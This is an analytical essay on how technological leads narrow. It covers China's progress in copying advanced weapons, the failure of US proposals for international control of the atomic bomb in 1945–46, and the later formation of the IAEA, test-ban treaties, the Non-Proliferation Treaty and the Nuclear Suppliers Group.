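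As weapons have become more complex, the older ways of catching up have become less effective. A Soviet spy ring obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. A single migrant also helps less, since any one of the more than 6,000 engineers who worked on the F-35 could take only a fraction of the knowledge abroad. Civilian industry is less help than it was when Krupp's steelmaking could be applied directly to battleships. Japan was a world leader in electronics when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much to produce.

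In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought milling machines that could make such propellers. The machines came from a Toshiba subsidiary and had Norwegian controls, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. This weakens the point about absorptive capacity a little, because a determined state can sometimes make up for a gap by buying equipment, if somebody is willing to sell.

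The article's main evidence is a comparison of Germany's battleships with China's stealth fighter, the J-20. China had almost every advantage over the Germany of 1906. Its military spending had grown by 920 per cent since 1991, while Germany's had doubled over a similar period, and it benefited from foreign investment and large-scale cyber espionage. Yet twenty years after the J-20 programme began, Gilli and Gilli judged the aircraft still inferior to the American F-22.

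The Diplomat objected to this comparison, saying that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth required new research. It suggested precision-guided munitions as a better modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those more effectively. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the type of innovation matters, but that the rise in complexity over 150 years matters far more. That may be right, but two cases cannot establish it. If choosing a different modern weapon changes the answer, the comparison measures the difficulty of stealth as well as the difficulty of copying in general.

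### Having it and using it

Horowitz, however, argues in his book on the spread of military innovations that cost and reorganisation limit the number of adopters. The Gillis quote him as writing that specific technologies are not hard to copy. In his account, armed forces struggle afterwards, when they must retrain officers, change career paths and give up old ideas about their main task. The two sides debated this in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the journal that had published the Gillis' article.

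The aircraft carrier fits Horowitz's theory. Britain built the first carriers, but for most of the years between the wars the Royal Air Force, which cared more about bombers, controlled the navy's aircraft. By 1939 American and Japanese carriers had better aircraft and more of them, so Britain had lost its lead without any failure of invention. Stealth fighters fit the Gillis' theory better, since an air force that already flies fighters needs less reorganisation to fly a stealthy one. The two theories are compatible, and whether the technology or the reorganisation is the greater obstacle probably depends on the weapon.

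Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most from the industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology (one with uses in almost every industry) most widely, whoever led in the newest sector. He has three cases:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery across many trades. France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics.
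- In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.
- In the late twentieth century Japan overtook American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips. It did not overtake the American economy, which adopted computers more widely and trained more software engineers.

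On this view, a leader can lose its monopoly on an invention and keep most of the benefit. Ding has only three cases, and he knew how each had turned out, so the theory needs a test on a rivalry that is still undecided. The theory is also about long-run economic power, which can take half a century to shift, while a navy facing a new battleship has less time to respond.

### China since 2019

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily copy America's advanced weapons or erode its superiority in military technology any time soon. But within three years, a 2021 Pentagon report placed China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), which quotes that report, attributed most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it also listed the difficulty of copying advanced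 technologies as a limit.

The prediction has looked weaker since then. In December 2024 two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities. Three months later the United States picked a design for its own next-generation fighter, the F-47, and planned a first flight in 2028, although it had flown secret demonstrators years earlier. In November 2025, eight years after the United States, China became the second country to commission an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, the *Fujian*. China has also probably built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force bought for service.

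The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece, goes further, claiming that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it. It emphasizes the air battle between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in which Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters. American officials told Reuters that these had shot down at least one Rafale, a modern French fighter in Indian service. This is evidence about Chinese missiles and radars, but it comes from one engagement, and the result also depended on pilots, tactics and what each side knew about the other's range. The battle supports the suggestion that China is good at precision-guided weapons, but it doesn't change the comparison with the F-22, which, unlike the Rafale, is a stealth aircraft.

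The best evidence for the Gillis' argument comes from technologies other than weapons. In 2025 Washington suspended exports of the American-French engines for China's C919 airliner for several weeks, and China had no engine of its own ready to replace them. China's prototype for extreme-ultraviolet lithography had not made a working chip by the end of 2025, and Reuters reported that the team behind it included former ASML engineers. Their involvement supports both sides of the debate, because China needed experienced engineers as well as patents, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict, but was able to hire some of them, much as Brown hired Slater.

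The Gillis seem to have been more right about why catching up is hard than about how long it would take China. They argued that an imitator must build its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers before stolen designs are of much use, and China has spent some thirty years doing that. Once a country has this base, their theory gives no strong reason to expect it to stay behind, and the country may no longer need to imitate at all. China still lags most clearly in airliner engines and lithography, where the leading firms are still improving their products.

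It is still unclear whether China has matched the United States in stealth itself. That depends on radar signatures, engine life and the quality of onboard software, and both governments keep reliable figures for these secret.

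## Why did the American nuclear monopoly produce no system of control?

How much the United States should concede for international control of the bomb depended partly on how long its monopoly would last. Well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of five. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory gave a similar warning in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. They wrote that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself "for more than a few years" because foreign scientists already knew the physics. They also wrote that other countries might have bombs within ten years, a looser estimate quoted in the Nuclear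 Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

General Groves, the head of the project, usually predicted that the American monopoly would last twenty years. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of attempts to control the bomb between 1944 and 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace much of his confidence to uranium. He and the British were secretly buying up the world's ore, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97 per cent of its output. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not quickly learn to refine it. Because the buying was secret, scientists who doubted his forecast could not examine the main reason for it. Groves also had influence with Truman, who in early 1946 expected a long monopoly.

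The official forecasts moved closer to the scientists' but were still wrong. The estimate of mid-1953 went back at least to July 1948, when the director of the CIA gave it to Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* and called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Five days after the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific. On 20 September CIA analysts, who had little contact with the scientists tracking the debris, issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. This account comes from Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, but a history published by the CIA says the forecast last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only "a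 few months", which was true only of the earliest possible date.

### Stimson's direct approach

The first chance to discuss control with Moscow came before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. That September the two leaders rejected the idea of informing the world as a step toward international control, according to the record enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

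In a July 1945 paper, later published by the State Department, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, asked how the United States could use its lead to help bring about political freedoms in Russia. By September he had concluded that demanding them would only cause resentment. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in four to twenty years, but he thought the exact date mattered much less than whether it would by then be a willing partner.

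Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, approach Moscow directly. All three countries would stop making and improving atomic bombs. The United States would lock up the ones it had, and no country would use one unless all three agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations could come in later, because Stimson expected the Soviet Union to distrust any offer first made at a large international meeting. He admitted that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He said nothing about inspection or what would happen if a country cheated.

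The cabinet discussed the memorandum on 21 September, and some members thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred a plan that Bush wrote in November, which put the negotiations in the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Byrnes liked this route because he would not have to deal with the Soviet Union on substantive matters immediately.

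Bush's plan also introduced stages. Countries would first exchange scientific information, then accept inspection, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. One memorandum from late 1945, also in the State Department's published files, suggested storing the bomb material in a form that would take time to prepare for use. This would have been a modest version of Stimson's offer to lock up the bombs, made voluntarily and in advance. The American proposal did not include this step.

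In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the following month.

### An owner instead of an inspector

Byrnes needed a proposal for the new commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how a bomb worked and wrote much of the board's proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

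*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons as unrealistic, along with a ban that relied on inspection alone. It used uranium mining as an example. If every country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out what the ore is for. Giving an international authority sole ownership of uranium would make any other mine a violation, whatever its owner intends.

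The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity the report classed as dangerous, including the production of fissile material. The authority would also do weapons research, so that no country could surprise it. National governments and companies could keep the safe activities, such as small research reactors. The safety of many of these depended on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Within weeks, Groves and other scientists correctly objected that denaturing would not work reliably.

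The authority would have no army, so it would rely for protection on spreading its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could seize plants nearby in response. The plan would thus do more to warn countries of an atomic war than to prevent one.

The consultants thought the authority had to begin by surveying and controlling raw materials. They left it to negotiators to decide when the United States would hand over its plants and bombs, and did not say whether the authority would destroy the bombs or keep them. Meanwhile the United States could continue production. They assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published this assurance, so Soviet officials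 could read it too.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of concessions

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed several of them. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, he demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, which permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto. Lilienthal's consultants had deliberately avoided both subjects. Baruch also returned most mining and refining to private companies, which weakened the idea that ownership would make cheating obvious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile only when the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

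Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put the steps in almost the opposite order. States would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both subject to the Security Council veto. Mines and plants would remain under national control.

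The table sets out who would have given up what in the four plans.

| Plan | Early Soviet concessions | Early American concessions | What happens to American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Stop work on a bomb | Stop making bombs and lock up existing ones | Stay in the United States, unusable without Soviet and British consent |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Allow a survey of ore and hand over control of it | Do the same, and share theoretical knowledge | Pass out of American ownership at a date to be negotiated |
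| Baruch, June 1946 | Reveal resources to a survey and accept punishment without a veto | Accept punishment without a veto | Go last, once nobody else can build one |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Promise not to make or use bombs | Make the same promise and destroy the stockpile | Go within three months |

If Baruch's plan had collapsed after its first stage, the United States would have kept its bombs and plants and gained a map of Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and gained little. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed at the same point, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to know whether a Soviet project was continuing. It could have built more, since it would still have had the only factories and people that had made a bomb. But Americans counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they were unwilling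 to lose it even for a few months.

Neither side changed its position much. On 31 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not put the plan into effect, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, but the talks continued, and in 1948 the delegates were discussing national quotas for atomic production. The Soviet Union considered quotas pointless without a ban on the weapons. The commission stopped work in July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in January 1952 and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission.

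### Did the American terms cause the failure?

The terms favoured the United States. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he argued, was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. The question became more pointed in July, when the US Navy exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks.

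The survey of Soviet resources would also have had military value. American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that inspection could have shown them where the atomic facilities were and made a preventive attack easier. The Soviet Union also could not expect much protection from the authority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in practice. His fear was reasonable in 1946, when the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations.

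Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto made agreement harder and gained him little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it without the Security Council's permission, as Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, and he could not easily retreat.

It is harder to say what a fair system of control would have been. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the American government would have exposed Soviet secrets, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments. Stimson's plan avoided the problem only by leaving out inspection, which would soon have made either side nervous.

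Still, the United States could have offered more without giving up much, because the advantage Baruch was protecting was mostly future production. The country had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Locking them up and pausing production would have been a visible concession, and American factories could have resumed work if the talks failed.

### Would Stalin have refused anything?

There is a case that Stalin would have refused any terms. He decided in August 1945 to build a bomb as fast as possible, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused that decision. Stalin also had many stolen American documents, so an offer to share scientific information was worth less to him than Stimson or Bush supposed.

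The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) examines cables from Soviet archives between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. At first reading, the cables seem to show that Stalin was willing to bargain. On 7 November 1946 Molotov asked permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspectors for general arms reductions should be separate from those for atomic energy, because the first job was temporary and the second permanent.

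The reasons behind the proposal make it less promising. Skobel'tsyn had complained in October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking them on this point. Molotov also placed the inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that the two men were following the talks carefully, but this does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and for that they needed a reasonable alternative to Baruch's plan.

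Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's testimony is valuable because he conducted the negotiations, but for the same reason it may have suited him to remember that nobody could have succeeded.

The documents are much better evidence about late 1946 than about September 1945. By the time of the cables, Stalin had seen Baruch's terms and had been building a bomb for over a year. Nobody had put Stimson's offer to him. He might have accepted a mutual halt and cheated, or used the offer to gain time, and his hostility to foreign inspectors makes a lasting agreement very unlikely. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If so, Stalin himself was part of the obstacle,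 and the failure is weaker evidence that a rival will never accept control.

### Did politics and secrecy rule out a better offer?

Zaidi and Dafoe collect evidence that domestic politics limited what the United States could offer. Polls in September 1945 found that about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although about 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Byrnes kept important members of Congress out of his diplomacy that autumn, and they undermined it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Lilienthal's consultants were at work, and reduced support for cooperation. That August, Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that barred exchanges of atomic information until effective international safeguards existed.

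The same political pressures explain Baruch's appointment, which Truman came to regret. The choice made some sense, because a treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a more generous plan from a negotiator whom senators distrusted might have failed there instead of at the United Nations. The atomic scientists, the best organised supporters of control, could do little to change the politics because they were putting most of their energy into keeping the American programme out of military hands.

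Secrecy also hurt the chances of an agreement on control. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that an attack on seventeen Soviet cities would require 196 bombs, counting reserves. The planners did not know that the country had fewer than ten. Truman did not have a clear figure until 1947, when Lilienthal told him and he was visibly shocked. People who thought they were being asked to give up a large arsenal naturally wanted major concessions in return. Groves's private knowledge of the uranium purchases had a similar effect, because a government that expected its monopoly to last twenty years had little reason to hurry toward an agreement.

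A better forecast might not have changed the policy. Many American officials thought they could stay ahead in the number and quality of their weapons even after a Soviet test, and they were right for a long time. Bush and Conant made the correct forecast in 1944, yet Bush still proposed giving up the bombs only as the last step toward international control.

Politics and secrecy explain the offer the United States made better than they explain why no agreement followed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have prevented it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would have made little difference. Given what the archives show about Stalin, this seems right for a durable system of control. It is less clearly right for a smaller measure, such as a temporary halt or an agreement to store bomb material, because the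 United States never offered one and nobody can check how Stalin would have answered.

### What the monopoly was worth in bargaining

Byrnes had expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had found it did not, which is one reason he accepted Bush's cooperative plan. Over the next three years the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe even though only the United States had nuclear weapons.

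Berlin was the most serious test. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States and Britain supplied more than two million people by air. In July Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. None had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, and that month he refused to transfer custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

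The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. It may have helped to stop the Soviets from shooting down the transport aircraft, which would have forced the city to give in much sooner but could have started a war. This effect is hard to separate from the ordinary fear of fighting the United States, whose economy was far larger. The airlift also did much to defeat the blockade by showing that the city could survive a winter.

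By the time of the later Berlin crisis, from 1958 to 1961, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons of its own. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly threatened the Western position in the city, but the Western garrisons stayed. That suggests the West did not need an American monopoly to hold Berlin. However, the United States still had ten to fifteen times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so the crisis does not show what would have happened at parity.

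The Korean War provides some evidence that the monopoly had restrained Stalin. Burr cites research suggesting that the Soviet test made him more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Communist victory in China in October 1949 and the earlier withdrawal of American troops from Korea probably encouraged him as well.

A few people wanted to use the monopoly to impose control. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The threat would have been difficult to carry out. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it did not know where many of the plants were. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe in response. Most Americans were tired after the Second World War and did not want to start another world war.

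### Acting while ahead

A 1946 American government paper, in the State Department's published files, argued that the country's lead would fade and that it should therefore act before others had bombs. The United States did so, presenting a detailed plan within a year of Hiroshima, while it was ahead in every sense, having demonstrated the bomb first and leading in usable weapons, factories and trained people. The plan's failure is good evidence that a monopoly, even combined with the world's largest economy, does not enable a state to found an institution that its main rival opposes.

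The lead may even have made agreement harder. Agreement required a country without a bomb to accept inspection before it had anything to trade, and a country with one to give up a real advantage in return for promises. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have allowed a bargain, because two equal powers can make equal cuts. This is plausible but counterfactual, and they also warn that the episode is a single observation.

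The American monopoly is a poor test of whether generosity by a leader works, because the United States offered to share control only on terms that kept it ahead until the last stage. Nor is it evidence that waiting would have been wiser. The Soviet Union's interest in limits could have grown once it had its own weapons to limit, but by then there were more bombs to count and more governments that wanted them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had a much narrower job than the authority Lilienthal had proposed. It did not own the world's uranium, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs.

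## How did nuclear institutions form as the lead narrowed, and have they held?

The main nuclear institutions in force today were formed between 1957 and 1975. By then the American monopoly had ended, but the Soviet Union still had fewer warheads than the United States. The table shows the American lead when each institution was formed, based on estimates of the two stockpiles.

| Institution | Date | American warheads per Soviet warhead | States that had tested a bomb |
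|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace proposal | December 1953 | 12 | 3 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 10 | 3 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 7 | 4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature | July 1968 | about 3 | 5 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, first meetings | 1975 | about 1.4 | 6 |

The closing gap between the two superpowers was one reason they came to agree on more. Another was that France and China tested bombs in the same years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both superpowers. Agreement was easier, too, because most of what they agreed on restricted other countries. After the Baruch Plan failed, none of these institutions required the United States to give up a bomb.

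### A fuel bank that became an inspectorate

In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for power stations, medicine and farming. The plan suited the United States because it was ahead. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

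The Soviet Union at first wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before it would discuss an international atomic agency. In 1954 its foreign minister, Molotov, also pointed out to his American counterpart that spreading power reactors would spread the material for bombs. The Soviet government still joined the talks that produced the IAEA.

The fuel bank remained minor because most governments preferred to get reactors and uranium directly from the United States. Inspection only gradually became the agency's main job. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and until about 1963 the Soviet Union sided with India in resisting strict rules. It then changed its position, probably because it had fallen out with China and feared that West Germany might get a bomb.

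Atoms for Peace also helped some countries towards the bomb. Peter Lavoy, a former American security official cited in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), judged that it probably sped up proliferation but also created many of the most important parts of today's system for preventing it. India is the clearest example. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no international inspectors checked that it did.

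### The test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept the right to test underground because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The partial ban needed no inspectors, since each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

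Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the treaty would help preserve the American lead because the Soviet Union would have to test underground, where the United States had more experience. Opponents replied that the Soviet Union had already tested much larger bombs in the atmosphere, and that the United States could now never catch up on bombs of that size. Each superpower could therefore think the ban protected one of its strengths, which may be why both accepted it.

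The partial ban has held for more than sixty years, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive debris across borders. France and China never signed it, but France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and China in 1980, and nobody has tested in the atmosphere since. The ban was fairly easy to comply with, because underground tests gave weapons designers most of what they needed.

A full ban on nuclear tests has been harder to achieve. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998. At the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020 and tried to delete a passage supporting the full ban. Other governments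 kept the passage in the draft (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

### The treaty and its cut-off date

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which began proposing one at the United Nations in 1958. The superpowers took it up seriously only after China's test in October 1964. An American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German crew members then held up the talks for two years, because the Soviet Union saw it as a disguised way to give West Germany nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the talks moved quickly, and in August 1967 the two governments put forward identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank.

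The final treaty is an exchange between two classes of state:

- Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. They also promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline.
- All other members promise not to make or acquire the weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
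- Every member keeps a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to do so promise to share it.

Non-aligned countries fought for the promises on disarmament and technology, which were not in the early American and Soviet drafts. The exchange is still lopsided, because inspectors can check whether Sweden has diverted plutonium, but nobody can show that a government has failed to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

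The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, although France and China did not join until 1992. Countries that tested later, such as India, can join only as non-nuclear states, which would require them to disarm. Indian diplomats have called this "nuclear apartheid".

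The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states is an unusual way of dealing with a narrowing lead. Members of other institutions have often adjusted quotas or votes as rivals caught up, but no state can qualify under the treaty once the date has passed. This has kept the rule stable, since a state gains no legal privilege by building a bomb now. The drawback is that India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the treaty, and any change that admitted them would reward what it forbids.

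The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with 46 members. Some states with active weapons programmes, such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, stayed out. Robichaud, in Asterisk, likens the early treaty to a white picket fence. Its initial term was 25 years, after which members would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

### How the United States lost its hold on reactor fuel

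In the 1960s the United States had a second nuclear lead, in the supply of fuel. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of one isotope has been raised from 0.7 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. Enriching it further produces material for a bomb. The United States had built three large enrichment plants for its weapons programme and had spare capacity once it had enough warheads. Until the early 1970s it enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries.

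Supplying enriched uranium gave the United States leverage over its customers for as long as their reactors ran. A country that bought American fuel had to accept safeguards on it and usually needed American permission before extracting plutonium from it. Breaking these terms could leave the country without electricity. The only way to avoid them was to buy a reactor that ran on unenriched uranium, such as Canada's, as India did.

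European governments disliked depending on one supplier. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, in the company now called Urenco. Their centrifuges used a small fraction of the electricity that the American process did. France organised a separate group, Eurodif, whose plant opened in 1979. The Soviet Union also began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s, at lower prices than the United States charged.

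The United States made the loss worse in 1974. With its enrichment plants fully booked, it stopped taking orders and told some existing customers, including Brazil, that it might not be able to supply them. The next year Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. West Germany went ahead with the deal despite American objections.

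In 1978 Congress tried to use the remaining American leverage by passing a law that required most foreign customers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards and renegotiate their supply agreements. The European Community refused to renegotiate on American terms. Presidents then waived the penalty for refusing every year until the two sides reached a new agreement in the mid-1990s. By the mid-1980s the United States had lost roughly half the market.

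The technology also spread directly from the new European industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home in 1975. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Suppliers agree on terms

India's test and the German sale to Brazil made it obvious that a buyer could avoid one exporter's strict conditions by going to another. The United States therefore invited the other main exporters to secret meetings in London. The Soviet Union came, as did France, which was still refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asterisk and Vermeer both date the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1974, the year of India's test, although the London meetings began in 1975.

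The group agreed on guidelines that exporters would apply through their own laws. In 1974, a separate committee of treaty members had already drawn up a "trigger list" of equipment that no member would export without IAEA safeguards. France and West Germany refused to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and plants, not only imported ones. The treaty's non-nuclear members had already accepted full-scope safeguards, so an exporter that required less was offering countries outside the treaty easier terms than members got.

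After publishing its guidelines in 1978, the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not hold another full meeting until 1991. Under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's ten-year rule for organisations, it would have counted as dead. But exporters kept applying the guidelines, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War led them to meet again. In 1992 they made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

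In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from that condition. American officials wanted India as a partner against China and thought India had a good export record. The exemption shows that the strongest member could still get the rules waived, even though it no longer controlled the supply of fuel. But it needed every member's consent, and several smaller members withheld theirs for days.

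Joint rules replaced some of the leverage that the United States lost when it stopped being the sole supplier, though the main rule took seventeen years to secure. The United States could also apply other kinds of pressure. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened its reactor financing and, more seriously, the alliance between the two countries.

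### The record

Comparing today's nine nuclear-armed states with the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared slightly overstates the treaty's success. According to Asterisk, Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by McNamara, who expected eight more states to be able to build a bomb within ten years (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and thought many more might follow later as costs fell. Four of the eight did build one. China and Israel had theirs before the treaty opened for signature, and India and South Africa built theirs while outside it.

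Still, almost everyone at the time expected much worse. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Dozens of countries have resisted it since then. South Africa disarmed and joined the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. The treaty now has 191 members by the usual count, which includes North Korea.

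North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and then froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed, it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served all but a day of the three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Other members have never formally settled whether it left, to avoid approving its exit.

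The safeguards detected the problem, but the treaty's members could not agree on a remedy that worked. In Iraq, the safeguards did not detect a large secret programme built in the 1980s, even though inspectors regularly visited the country's declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but it applies only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it.

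In May 1995, after two years of lobbying by American diplomats, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear states promised a full test ban, and the conference called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Non-nuclear states gave up their best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty lapse. The decision shows that most governments wanted to keep the treaty after the Cold War, but it is not evidence that the treaty could last without a dominant founder, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and the United States was stronger relative to its rivals than it had been since the 1940s.

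### The 2026 review conference

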